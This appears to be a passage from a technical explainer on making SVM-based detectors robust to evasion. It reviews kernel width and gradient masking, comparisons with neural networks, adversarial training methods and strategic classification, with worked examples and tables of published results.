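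The training budget can differ from the budget the owner expects attackers to have. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) tunes the training budget together with the ordinary penalty on the weights, choosing the pair that gives the lowest error of the kind under study. Zhou and colleagues recommend starting from attacks that experts consider plausible and raising the assumed strength until performance starts to fall. They advise a $C_\delta$ of 0.5 or less for the restrained model. At $C_\delta = 0.1$, however, accuracy without an attack on their well-separated artificial data was only 88%, versus 100% for the ordinary SVM, so a setting near 0.5 seems better when most traffic is harmless.

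A budget can also vary between inputs. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025), which covers the regression version of the SVM, places a region of possible changes around each data point and allows its shape and size to depend on the point. In a message filter, for example, a long message might get a larger budget because its sender can change more words without losing the meaning. Some attackers, such as strategic users, have no fixed budget. They stop when the drawbacks of a change outweigh its benefit to them, which requires a different loss.

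## Choosing and training a kernel SVM to withstand perturbation

The formula for the worst change to a training example works only for a linear SVM. The owner of a kernel SVM can choose a kernel and settings that make evasion harder, or train against an approximation of the worst change. Choosing a kernel adds little computation to training, but the result is easy to misjudge because some settings stop a particular attack without moving the boundary further from the inputs.

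### How the kernel's width affects an attack

Take the earlier one-feature detector, with an attack at 0 and a benign example at 4, but with no offset and an adjustable width:

$$f(x) = e^{-\gamma x^2} - e^{-\gamma (x-4)^2}.$$

The two terms are equal at $x = 2$ for every $\gamma$, so the boundary always lies there, and an attack starting at −0.5 has to move 2.5 to reach it. With $\gamma = 0.05$, the slope at −0.5 is −0.11, so gradient descent moves right and crosses the boundary. With $\gamma = 1$, the slope is 0.78, so descent moves left and fails, as it did before. The slope changes sign at $\gamma = \ln 9 / 20$, or about 0.11. Above that value, the kernel masks the gradient but doesn't make the detector harder to evade.

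In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, Han and Rubinstein found the same abrupt change in SVMs trained on real data. They trained Gaussian SVMs on pairs of handwritten digits and on spam, then tried to reverse each decision within 30 steps of gradient descent. The table shows their results for the digits 3 and 4. Its last column is the share of the support vectors for 3 that lie within $2/\sqrt{\gamma}$ of a support vector for 4.

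| $\gamma$ | Accuracy without attack | Attack succeeds on 3s | Attack succeeds on 4s | Support vectors near the other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.025 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 82.5% | 61.7% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 11.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 5.3% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

The attack always succeeded against linear SVMs. On the spam data, narrowing the kernel from $\gamma = 0.2$ to $\gamma = 100$ cut the share of spam that evaded the SVM from 41.8% to 13.3%. Accuracy without an attack was 91.4% at $\gamma = 100$, 1.5 points below its peak.

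Han and Rubinstein propose using the last column to predict vulnerability before running any attack. If the support vectors of the two classes are far apart compared with the kernel's width, a search moving from one class toward the other gets stuck in the flat area between them. The measure is only a rough guide. In the one-feature example, it puts the switch at $\gamma = 0.25$ instead of 0.11. On a set of scanned postal digits with $\gamma = 0.06$, 98.3% of the support vectors for the digit 1 were near the other class, 0, yet the attack succeeded on only 8.0% of the 1s. Even an accurate version would predict only whether one kind of search fails, which is weak evidence of how far inputs are from the boundary.

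A second attack by Han and Rubinstein shows that the narrow kernel had provided little protection. Plain gradient descent on a multiclass SVM lowers the current class's score, but it can lower the scores of other classes too. The new attack instead lowers the ratio of the current class's score to the runner-up's. On ten-class MNIST with $\gamma = 0.5$, this raised the success rate from about 24% to 100%, with changes of about the same total size. The rate stayed at 100% for every $\gamma$ they tried from 0.01 to 10.

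This attack can't be used on a two-class detector, because one class's score is always the negative of the other's and the ratio never changes. That doesn't make the two-class results in the table trustworthy, because a different attack can still work. In the one-feature example, a search that aims at the benign example crosses the boundary at any $\gamma$.

A narrow kernel may still provide some real robustness. As $\gamma$ grows, the nearest support vector dominates the score. If the support vectors have equal weights and the offset is zero, the boundary runs midway between neighbours of opposite classes, so an attacker starting at one must move half the distance to the other to cross it. But if the offset favours "benign", a short step away from the known attacks is enough to evade detection, as in the earlier example with an offset of −0.1.

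### Kernel SVMs compared with neural networks

Yadav and colleagues ran a much broader comparison. Their main tests used Fashion-MNIST, QMNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and KMNIST, which contains handwritten Japanese characters. They trained kernel classifiers with the hinge loss (an SVM), the squared error and the logistic loss, $\ln(1 + e^{-y f(x)})$ for two classes. The logistic loss resembles the hinge loss but never quite reaches zero, so it always rewards a larger margin. Besides the Gaussian kernel, they used the *Laplacian* kernel,

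$$k(u, v) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert u - v \rVert}{\sigma}\right),$$

which depends on the distance itself instead of its square. The *length scale* $\sigma$ plays the part of the width.

For most of the comparisons, they ran PGD with 100 steps and a version that adapts its step size, and used the lower accuracy. They chose every model's settings by its accuracy on unaltered images, so they didn't tune any of the kernel classifiers for robustness. The table shows accuracy under PGD for some of the models, with ten classes. The budget is the most the attack can change any pixel, in brightness steps out of 255. LeNet is a small convolutional network and WideResNet a much larger one, both with ordinary training.

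| Model | Fashion, no attack | Fashion, 8 steps | Fashion, 20 steps | KMNIST, no attack | KMNIST, 8 steps | KMNIST, 20 steps | KMNIST, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian SVM | 89.6% | 50.7% | 8.3% | 93.1% | 83.0% | 49.5% | 3.9% |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.0% | 69.1% | 34.8% | 90.5% | 82.9% | 60.4% | 11.4% |
| Laplacian, logistic loss | 88.2% | 73.0% | 48.2% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 62.6% | 12.5% |
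| LeNet | 90.5% | 26.9% | 0.2% | 95.5% | 87.3% | 57.6% | 4.1% |
| WideResNet | 93.6% | 0.02% | 0% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 30.7% | 0.05% |

On Fashion-MNIST the kernel classifiers are far ahead. At a budget of 8 steps, the Laplacian SVM classifies 69.1% of the images correctly, while WideResNet gets almost none right. The SVMs do less well on KMNIST. In these figures the Gaussian SVM is behind LeNet at every budget up to 40 steps, although Yadav and colleagues write that SVMs with either kernel outperform LeNet. The Laplacian SVM doesn't overtake LeNet until somewhere between 12 and 20 steps, and WideResNet is the best of the five classifiers at 8 steps. The ranking depends on the budget, so whether an owner should prefer an SVM may depend on how large a change they expect.

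### How much the loss matters

Yadav and colleagues report that, on KMNIST with a budget of 40 steps, the Gaussian kernel with the logistic loss kept an accuracy of 73.4%. The Gaussian SVM kept 16.2% and the version with squared error 12.5%. (Their appendix gives the SVM only 3.9% under PGD, the figure in the table above, but the gap between the SVM and the logistic loss is very large either way.) Two adversarially trained networks kept 28.0% and 20.1%, although they had been trained for changes of 16 steps, well below the budget of 40 used in this test.

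All three Gaussian classifiers use the same kernel, which suggests that the loss makes a large difference, but differences in tuning and multiclass design could each account for part of the gap. Yadav and colleagues searched length scales from 0.05 to 6 for the SVM and also tuned its regularisation. For the logistic loss, they searched length scales from 0.5 to 4 and tuned a learning rate instead. The ten-class SVM also consists of a separate two-class SVM for every pair of classes, while the logistic classifier scores all ten classes together.

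The Laplacian results give a more cautious estimate. At 40 steps, the logistic loss gains only about one point over the hinge loss on KMNIST, but on Fashion-MNIST its accuracy is 30.6%, compared with 4.5% for the hinge loss. The effect of the loss can evidently be large, but it depends on the data and the kernel. Because a detector has only two classes, its owner can train both versions with the same kernel and length scale and compare them directly.

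Yadav and colleagues also tested classifiers on each of the 45 possible pairs of classes in each dataset, since separating two classes is closer to what a detector does. At larger budgets, kernel classifiers with the logistic loss were more robust than every other ordinarily trained model. For one pair of clothing classes at 20 steps, the version with a Gaussian kernel was 70.3 percentage points more accurate than a fully connected network. Without an attack, the logistic classifiers were competitive with the networks on most pairs.

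With ten classes, the Gaussian classifier with logistic loss was more robust than the Gaussian SVM but less accurate on unaltered Fashion-MNIST images (87.0% compared with 89.6%). For a detector, a loss of 2.6 points could matter a great deal or not at all, depending on whether the extra mistakes are false alarms.

### Whether the attacks were strong enough

Yadav and colleagues checked for gradient masking with SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient by comparing the model's outputs at pairs of nearby points. SPSA was weaker than PGD against all the kernel SVMs, which they take as evidence that PGD was not relying on misleading gradients.

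The check can catch an erratic gradient but can't rule out the problem in the one-feature example. SPSA measures the surface by moving each pixel by at most 0.001, so in a flat region it finds the same flat surface as PGD does. At −0.5 with $\gamma = 1$, it would move left too. The published SPSA figures for the Gaussian classifier with logistic loss also cover Fashion-MNIST and QMNIST but not KMNIST, where that classifier did best. The 73.4% is therefore an upper limit that a search aimed at images of other classes might lower.

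Yadav and colleagues report that kernel classifiers are robust "with proper tuning", but they cite a 2021 thesis by Wang that tested linear and Gaussian SVMs and found that they were not robust. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as robust. A Gaussian SVM whose accuracy on Fashion-MNIST falls from 89.6% to 50.7% does much better than LeNet, but few owners would call such a detector secure. The same applies to the Gaussian PDF detector that Biggio and colleagues evaded.

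### Smoothness, length scale and regularisation

The Laplacian and Gaussian kernels are both *Matérn* kernels. A parameter $\nu$ sets how smooth the score is, from 0.5 for the Laplacian kernel to infinity for the Gaussian. Yadav and colleagues found that less smooth kernels were more robust on KMNIST, QMNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but saw no clear pattern on Fashion-MNIST. These tests used squared error, so they are only indirect evidence about SVMs. However, the Laplacian SVM's lead over the Gaussian SVM at large perturbation budgets also suggests that less smooth kernels are more robust.

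A gradient attack is less likely to stall on a Laplacian kernel than on a Gaussian one, because the Laplacian slope shrinks more slowly with distance. With $\sigma = 1$, a support vector with $\alpha = 1$ contributes a slope of 0.37 at distance 1, 0.05 at distance 3 and 0.007 at distance 5. The Gaussian slopes given earlier are far smaller at distances 3 and 5. If both kernels show the same robust accuracy under a gradient attack, the Laplacian result is therefore more believable.

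Shorter length scales generally made the Laplacian kernel more robust to strong attacks, sometimes at the expense of accuracy on unaltered images. With the Gaussian kernel, the effect varied between datasets. Stronger regularisation helped against large changes on the three main datasets but gave no consistent benefit on SVHN. However, these classifiers were trained with squared error and attacked with PGD, and Han and Rubinstein's first attack failed when the length scale was short. An owner should choose the length scale by robust accuracy on validation data, using an attack that can also start from benign examples.

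*Recursive feature machines* let the kernel learn which features matter by repeatedly rescaling them according to the slope of the score. On SVHN with a Gaussian kernel, this raised accuracy from 62.6% to 82.5% without an attack but lowered it from 34.4% to 21.3% under an attack with a budget of 8 steps. This is probably because stretching the most useful directions also makes the score steeper along them.

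The advantage of kernels is less certain outside the small greyscale images. Kernel classifiers beat the fully connected network on four of the five pairs of classes tested from CIFAR-10, by up to 4%. But LeNet was more robust than the kernel classifiers to changes limited in the maximum norm.

Yadav and colleagues also tested tabular data, including a phishing website dataset, which is their closest to a detector's job. The attack obeyed rules about which combinations of features can occur. At the smallest attack budget, a squared-error kernel classifier correctly classified 31.1% of the phishing data, a fully connected network 42.0% and a recursive feature machine 63.5%. These figures cover only the altered examples that obeyed the rules, and those examples can differ from model to model. On census data, the network was more accurate than both kernel methods. Yadav and colleagues did not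 test SVMs on these tables, so a detector's owner can't assume that the results on images carry over to keyword counts or website properties.

### Random features can hide a weakness

*Random features* are a common way to speed up a kernel SVM. For the Gaussian kernel, they rely on the fact that

$$e^{-\gamma \lVert u - v \rVert^2} = \text{average of } \cos\bigl(\omega \cdot (u - v)\bigr)$$

when each component of $\omega$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $2\gamma$. The software draws a fixed number of these frequencies and turns each one into a feature of the input. A linear classifier on the new features then approximates the kernel classifier, and scoring an input no longer requires comparing it with every support vector.

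Approximating the kernel with random features can reduce robustness even when accuracy looks acceptable. Yadav and colleagues used up to 60,000 random features and found that robustness with the Gaussian kernel rose steadily as the number of features increased. With enough features, these classifiers were often more robust than the neural networks.

With the Laplacian kernel, the frequencies come from a distribution that produces some extremely large values. A frequency of 1,000 adds a ripple to the score that repeats every 0.006 units, so the slope at one point is almost no help in predicting the score a short distance away. This weakened the gradient attack PGD. On KMNIST at 8 steps, a Laplacian classifier with 50,000 random features had an accuracy of 84.6% under PGD but only 30.1% under SPSA, which doesn't use the gradient. At 20 steps the figures were 81.1% and 8.6%. An owner who replaces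 an exact kernel with random features therefore has to repeat the whole robustness test, including an attack like SPSA.

### Why adversarial training is harder with a kernel

In principle, a kernel SVM can use the same robust hinge loss as a linear one, because it is linear in the kernel's feature space, but the attacker's options are harder to describe there. An attacker who can move an input $x$ by a Euclidean distance of up to $\varepsilon$ can reach any point in a ball around $x$. The kernel maps this ball to a curved set in the feature space, and no general formula gives the lowest-scoring point in that set.

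Wu, Hu and Gu (2021), in *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients*, replace the curved set with a larger one that is easier to handle. They use a result by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, which encloses the curved set in a ball around the input's position $\phi(x)$. For the Gaussian kernel, its radius is

$$r = \sqrt{2 - 2e^{-\gamma\varepsilon^2}}.$$

This is the distance between two inputs in the feature space, as used earlier for certified bounds. The worst loss over the ball has a simple formula,

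$$\max\bigl(0,\ 1 - y f(x) + rN\bigr),$$

where $N$ is the function norm from those bounds. Training on this loss is a convex problem. (Wu and colleagues warn that the version of this formula in the 2021 conference proceedings contains an error, so an implementer should use the corrected paper.)

The method, called Adv-SVM, guards against every attack that is possible, but also against many that are not. Suppose a detector has one support vector, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, which makes $N = 1$. With a budget of 0.1, the formula allows the score to fall by 0.14 for any input. An attacker can actually lower it by 0.07 at distance 1 from the support vector, and by only 0.00006 at distance 3.

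Wu and colleagues describe the ball as a tight cover, while Yadav and colleagues say that bounds of this kind are often over-conservative. Both descriptions are defensible. A smaller ball around $\phi(x)$ would miss some perturbed inputs, because an input moved by the full budget ends up exactly at distance $r$. But almost none of the other points in the ball correspond to an input.

This limits the budgets for which the method can work. Suppose the two classes are the same size. In the feature space of a Gaussian kernel, two inputs are never more than $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so the scores of an attack and a benign example can't differ by more than $\sqrt{2}N$. Their combined robust loss is therefore at least

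$$2 - \sqrt{2}N + 2rN.$$

A detector with all its weights at zero has a combined loss of 2. Once $r$ reaches $1/\sqrt{2}$, no other weights give a lower loss, and training produces a detector that gives every input the same score. With the Gaussian kernel, this happens when the budget reaches $0.54/\sqrt{\gamma}$, or 38% of the kernel's width.

In the one-feature example with $\gamma = 1$, the attack and the benign example are 4 apart, so an attacker with a budget of 1 can't reach the midpoint. Yet Adv-SVM with the same budget would set all the weights to zero. The owner can avoid this with a wider kernel, but may lose detail that the detector needs. For CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 features, a Euclidean ball that contains every change of up to 8 brightness steps per feature has a radius of 1.74. Covering all those changes would require a $\gamma$ below about 0.095.

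### What Adv-SVM achieved

Computing the kernel for every pair of training examples would be too slow on large datasets. Wu and colleagues avoid this by sampling training examples and random features during training, and they prove that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of steps. They tested the method with a Gaussian kernel on pairs of similar classes. The table shows accuracy for CIFAR-10 cars and trucks and for the digits 0 and 4 from an enlarged version of MNIST. "Linear" is the free-range linear SVM of Zhou and colleagues. FGSM and PGD had a budget of 8 brightness steps. The ZOO attack uses only the detector's scores.

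| Data and training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, ordinary kernel SVM | 75.7% | 65.1% | 63.3% | 47.3% | 52.8% |
| Vehicles, Adv-SVM | 75.2% | 74.7% | 66.4% | 51.8% | 54.9% |
| Vehicles, linear | 73.7% | 70.0% | 60.4% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Digits, ordinary kernel SVM | 99.5% | 98.8% | 97.8% | 89.4% | 91.9% |
| Digits, Adv-SVM | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 95.5% | 95.3% |
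| Digits, linear | 98.4% | 97.6% | 98.8% | 87.3% | 88.4% |

Adv-SVM was almost as accurate as the ordinary kernel SVM without an attack and more accurate under all four attacks. On the vehicles, the gain was nearly ten points against FGSM but about three against PGD, the stronger version of the same attack. Adv-SVM took about as long to train as the ordinary kernel SVM. Training on the vehicles took 19 minutes, compared with 11 hours for the linear method, which used a general-purpose solver.

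The attacks look doubtful. On a linear SVM, PGD should give the same accuracy as FGSM with the same budget. In the table, the linear SVM's accuracy under PGD is almost ten points lower on vehicles and slightly higher on digits. These gaps are too large to be noise in averages of ten runs and suggest that at least one of the attacks did not target the linear SVM's own weights properly.

The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget, so a thorough search should succeed on almost every image. An accuracy of 95.5% probably means that the search usually failed. The figures show that Adv-SVM classifies these particular altered images better than an ordinary kernel SVM does, but they don't show how far Adv-SVM's boundary is from the inputs.

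Using too few random features may also have limited the method's performance. Wu and colleagues used 1,024, whereas Yadav and colleagues got their most robust Gaussian classifiers with tens of thousands.

### Penalising the slope at each training example

Yadav and colleagues approximate the attacker in the input space instead. For a small budget, the worst change moves the score by about the budget times the dual norm of the slope, as in the linearised distance formula. They add this amount to the loss of every training example. With the logistic loss and a budget $\varepsilon$ in the maximum norm, training minimises

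$$\sum_i \ln\bigl(1 + e^{-y_i f(x_i)}\bigr) + \varepsilon \sum_i \lVert \nabla f(x_i) \rVert_1 + \frac{\lambda}{2} N^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the ordinary regularisation.

A more exact version would multiply each slope by the loss's sensitivity to the score at that example, but this would make the problem non-convex, so Yadav and colleagues assume the maximum sensitivity everywhere. As a result, examples far on the correct side of the boundary get the full penalty too, even though a small change there does no harm. With a linear score, the slope is the same at every example, and the penalty becomes the number of examples times $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of the weights. Xu and colleagues considered this penalty far too conservative for a linear SVM. A kernel classifier has more freedom to avoid it, because its score can be flat at the training examples and steep between them.

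That freedom is also a weakness. In the earlier example with the score $1.5e^{-d^2} - 0.5$, where $d$ is the distance to the only support vector, the slope at the support vector is zero. The penalty there is therefore zero too, even though a move of 0.9 lowers the score from 1 to 0.17. The approximation works only while the slope stays roughly constant within the budget, so a narrow kernel needs a small budget.

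An ordinary kernel SVM needs one number per training example, its $\alpha_i$. Here the solution also depends on the slopes of the kernel at the training examples:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i) + \sum_i \beta_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} k(x, x_i).$$

Each $\beta_i$ has one entry per feature, so an image with 784 pixels requires 785 numbers, counting $\alpha_i$. The training algorithm keeps a worst-case change for each example. It moves this change slightly in the direction in which the score changes fastest, cuts it back to the budget and then adjusts the $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$. Training took about 15 minutes on two classes, compared with about two seconds for an ordinary kernel SVM, and about 24 hours on ten classes.

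On KMNIST, Yadav and colleagues trained for a budget of 16 brightness steps. The resulting Gaussian classifier was 82.4% accurate under attacks of 20 steps, compared with 60.4% for the Laplacian SVM and 49.5% for the Gaussian SVM. Its accuracy without an attack was 88.4%, almost five points below the Gaussian SVM's. On Fashion-MNIST, it had the lowest accuracy on unaltered images of any model they compared.

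None of these results is for an SVM. The argument for this form of solution requires the loss and the kernel to be twice differentiable. The hinge loss has a corner where the margin equals 1, and the Laplacian kernel has a sharp peak at distance zero, so the method doesn't directly cover either. Extending it to the hinge loss seems possible, since the convex version mainly needs a limit on how fast the loss can change, and the hinge loss never changes faster than the score. Until somebody tests that, an owner who wants this kind of training has to use the logistic loss, which means the detector is no longer strictly an SVM.

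## Setting the boundary when people adapt to it

*Strategic classification* studies where to put the boundary when users change a message only if getting it through is worth the effort. It treats the problem as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds after seeing it. The owner publishes a classifier, and each user then decides whether to change their message's features.

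Brückner and Scheffer applied such games to adversarial prediction in 2011. Their work dealt with people who want to mislead the classifier, according to *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). Hardt and colleagues introduced the version with self-interested people in 2016. The usual examples are applicants for loans, jobs and university places.

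In this literature, "positive" means the outcome that people want. People want a detector to pass their messages, so in this section the detector passes messages with positive scores and flags those with negative scores.

### How far people move

If a person gains $V$ by passing and loses $c$ for each unit of change, they will move at most $a = V/c$. People who already pass stay where they are. Those who don't pass but are within $a$ of the boundary move to the nearest point on it. Everyone else stays put and gets flagged, because they would lose more by moving to the boundary than they would gain by passing.

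Strategic users all want their messages to pass, whether harmless or not. A worst-case attacker with a budget of $a$ gets the same attacks through as they do, but it wants every decision to be wrong, so it also pushes harmless messages across the boundary to get them flagged.

With a linear score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, a move of size $a$ can raise the score by at most $a$ times the dual norm of the weights. In terms of people's original features, the *effective boundary* is therefore

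$$w \cdot x + b + a\lVert w \rVert_q = 0,$$

which is parallel to the published boundary and a distance $a$ away from it. The owner can undo the shift by subtracting $a\lVert w \rVert_q$ from the offset. Shen and colleagues prove for any norm that if a linear classifier gets everyone's original features right, the stricter version gets their changed features right.

The seven-message filter with $C = 1$ passes messages with up to three counted items. Suppose removing an item lowers a person's payoff by 1 and passing raises it by 2, so $a = 2$ in the sum norm. People who are indifferent make the change, and a message exactly on the boundary passes.

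| Items in the original message | Limit 3, nobody adapts | Limit 3, people adapt | Limit 1, people adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 2 | Passes | Passes | Passes after removing 1 |
| 3 | Passes | Passes | Passes after removing 2 |
| 4 | Flagged | Passes after removing 1 | Flagged |
| 5 | Flagged | Passes after removing 2 | Flagged |
| 6 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |

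With a limit of 1, the filter makes the same decisions as the original filter would if nobody adapted.

Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) write in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* that adaptation can never make a fully published classifier more accurate. The stricter filter is a counterexample if the messages with two or three items are harmless, because it wrongly flags them when nobody adapts and passes them when people do.

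### The cost to honest people

Tightening the limit from 3 to 1 changes who has to edit their messages. With a limit of 3, only people with four or five items have to, and many of them are attackers. With a limit of 1, attackers with four items give up, while honest customers with two or three have to rephrase. Hikri and Rosenfeld measure the effect on honest people by the *social burden*, the average effort they would need to pass, including effort they would refuse to make. For five honest customers with 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 items, the stricter limit raises the burden from 0 to 0.6.

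Honest people may not have to move if the gap between the classes is wide. Shen and colleagues give an example with four honest people at (−1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1), two people who should be refused at (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and $a = 0.5$ in the Euclidean norm. The maximum-margin line is $x_2 = 0$, and everyone is 1 away from it. After the shift, the published rule is $x_2 \ge 0.5$, which all four honest people already satisfy.

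The line $x_1 + 2x_2 = 0$ also separates the two groups, but the person at (−1, 1) is only 0.45 away from it. After the same shift, this person has to move by 0.05 to pass. The classifier makes no mistakes in either case, so you could not see the difference from its accuracy.

The owner needs the full shift only if people's original features can lie right next to the boundary. If everybody starts at least $d$ from the middle line, those who should be refused can get at most $a - d$ past it. Any threshold between $a - d$ and $d$ stops them without making an honest person move. Such a threshold exists whenever $a$ is less than $2d$. With the tilted line, for example, a shift of 0.1 would be enough.

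### Why the ordinary hinge loss fails

Simulating everyone's changes and training on the changed examples with the ordinary hinge loss works badly, as Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) explain in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*. Everyone who moves lands exactly on the boundary, where the score is 0 and the hinge loss is 1. If training adjusts the weights slightly, these people move to the new boundary and their loss is still 1, so the examples that matter most provide no gradient for adjusting the weights.

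The SVM also can't use the width of the margin to choose between classifiers, because the smallest margin is zero once anyone moves in response to the boundary.

Their *strategic hinge loss* uses the original features and measures from the effective boundary:

$$\max\bigl(0,\ 1 - y\,(f(x) + a\lVert w \rVert_q)\bigr),$$

with $y = +1$ for a harmless message and $y = -1$ for an attack. The table compares the two losses when $a\lVert w \rVert_q = 1$.

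| Original score | Harmless, hinge after moving | Harmless, strategic hinge | Attack, hinge after moving | Attack, strategic hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| −0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The hinge loss on moved data is flat between −1 and 0 and jumps at −1, where moving becomes worthwhile. The strategic hinge avoids both problems. It counts movement as helpful for harmless messages and dangerous for attacks. Levanon and Rosenfeld show that replacing strategic users with worst-case attackers turns the same formula into the robust hinge loss, which counts movement as dangerous for both classes.

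On synthetic data that was easy to optimise, the strategic hinge and the hinge loss on moved examples both reached roughly the best possible accuracy with all the training examples, but the strategic hinge needed fewer. On harder data, the hinge loss on moved examples never reached the best accuracy. Its accuracy on the training set was also poor, so the cause was not overfitting.

The strategic hinge is unnecessary for a linear SVM whose users all have the same $a$. Substituting $b'$ for $b + a\lVert w \rVert_q$ turns the strategic hinge into the ordinary hinge loss with offset $b'$. The owner can therefore train an ordinary SVM on original messages, such as ones collected before anybody knew about the filter, and then subtract $a\lVert w \rVert_q$ from the offset.

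The strategic hinge becomes useful when attackers and honest people have different reasons to adapt. Suppose attackers will move up to $a_A$ and honest people up to $a_H$. A similar substitution gives honest messages the ordinary hinge loss and attacks the loss

$$\max\bigl(0,\ 1 + w \cdot x + b' + (a_A - a_H)\lVert w \rVert_q\bigr).$$

Only the difference between the two distances affects training, as if attackers could move up to $a_A - a_H$ and honest people could not move at all. The problem stays convex as long as attackers are willing to move at least as far as honest people. If honest people are willing to move farther, the problem generally isn't convex, and training can stop at a suboptimal solution.

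Levanon and Rosenfeld's largest test involved users who want a correct decision rather than a favourable one. They used 290 shoppers' ratings of coats and simulated how shoppers would adjust their profiles to get better recommendations. With 24 past ratings per shopper, the strategic loss improved accuracy by up to 6.4% over the standard hinge loss. This is weak evidence about how the loss would perform in a detector, because attackers want the wrong decision.

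### How adaptation bends a curved boundary

When the boundary is curved, people in different places move in different directions. A message passes if it lies within $a$ of the published pass region, so the effective pass region is the published one enlarged by $a$ on every side. A circular pass region of radius $r$ grows to radius $r + a$, while a flagged circle of radius $r$ surrounded by passing inputs shrinks to $r - a$.

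Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, turn this into a rule for any smooth boundary. *Curvature* $k$ is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits the boundary best at a point. It is positive if the pass region is on the inside of the circle and negative if the flagged region is. For Euclidean changes, adaptation turns $k$ into

$$\frac{k}{1 + ak}.$$

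The table applies this with $a = 1$.

| Published boundary | Curvature | Effective boundary | Effective curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass circle, radius 0.5 | 2 | Radius 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Straight line | 0 | Straight line | 0 |
| Flagged circle, radius 2 | −0.5 | Radius 1 | −1 |
| Flagged circle, radius 1.25 | −0.8 | Radius 0.25 | −4 |
| Flagged circle, radius 0.5 | −2 | None | None |

Adaptation smooths only the parts of a boundary that bulge out of the pass region and sharpens the parts that bulge into it. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld had expected it to smooth every boundary. In more than two dimensions, the formula applies to the curvature in each direction separately.

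Where the curvature is below $-1/a$, the boundary point vanishes, meaning it no longer affects who passes. In the last row, everyone in the small flagged circle can reach its edge. A point on a gentle curve can also vanish if everyone who would have moved to it can reach another part of the boundary.

An outward corner of the pass region becomes an arc of radius $a$, because people can approach it from a range of directions. New corners appear at spots equally far from several boundary points.

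An owner with a kernel SVM can't correct for adaptation just by raising the threshold, because this moves the boundary further in some places than in others. Suppose two support vectors are far apart, and the score at distance $d$ is $1.5\,e^{-d^2} - 0.5$ around the first and $0.75\,e^{-d^2} - 0.5$ around the second. At a threshold of zero, their pass regions are circles with radii of 1.05 and 0.64. If $a = 0.5$, the radius of each published circle should be 0.5 smaller, which requires a threshold of 0.61 for the first and 0.24 for the second. At 0.61 the second circle disappears, and at 0.24 the first is still too large.

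One correction that works is to publish only the points for which everything within a distance $a$ is also in the intended pass region. Adaptation then enlarges the region again, though it can't restore parts too narrow to contain a circle of radius $a$.

### Boundaries that can't exist

Every published pass point lets in everyone within $a$ of it, which makes some effective boundaries impossible. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld list four kinds of pass region that no classifier can produce once people adapt:

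- one that fits inside a circle of radius $a$
- one with a narrow strip where every point is within $a$ of the boundary
- one whose boundary has a curvature above $1/a$ anywhere
- one with a sharp outward corner between straight edges

A Gaussian-kernel SVM is *universal*, meaning that with enough support vectors it can approximate practically any boundary. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld show that the SVM loses this property when people adapt. It can still learn any published boundary, but some effective boundaries, such as a pass circle with a radius of $0.9a$, can't be produced by any published boundary. Neural networks have the same limitation, so it isn't a reason to choose them over an SVM.

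The security newsletter in the seven-message example illustrates the limitation. It lies at (3, 3), between attacks at (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 4), and a Gaussian SVM passed it earlier by accepting a small pocket around it. We treat the counts as continuous and measure changes in the Euclidean norm. If $a$ is below 1, the pocket still works. At $a = 1$, the two nearest attacks can move into it. The owner can then move the pocket to one side, out of the attacks' reach, but the newsletter has to be edited to get there. Once $a$ reaches about 1.58, at least one attack can reach every point the newsletter can reach, so no filter can pass the newsletter and stop all three attacks.

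Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld construct extreme cases in which perfectly separable classes become almost inseparable when people adapt. If honest people and attackers alternate at whole numbers along a line, no classifier can get more than 70% right with $a = 2$, or about 55% with $a = 10$.

They also measured the effect on less extreme data. They drew 25 points for each class from two overlapping clouds and calculated the best accuracy that any classifier could reach. Without adaptation, it is always 100%. With adaptation, it fell as the clouds moved closer together and as $a$ increased from 0.5 to 2, but when the overlap was large it stayed well above the best linear result. These accuracies were measured on the same points used to choose the classifier. A classifier that gets 100% on two heavily overlapping clouds has memorised individual points, so part of the accuracy lost to adaptation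 would not have carried over to new data. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld also suggest that adaptation may prevent some overfitting.

In another experiment, they generated random polynomial boundaries of degree 1 to 10 by fitting polynomial SVMs to random points, then looked for the lowest degree that could describe the effective boundary. This degree hardly changed when $a$ was small, and rose when $a$ was larger because of the new corners. At the largest values of $a$, it fell considerably for the most complicated boundaries because much of the original boundary had vanished.

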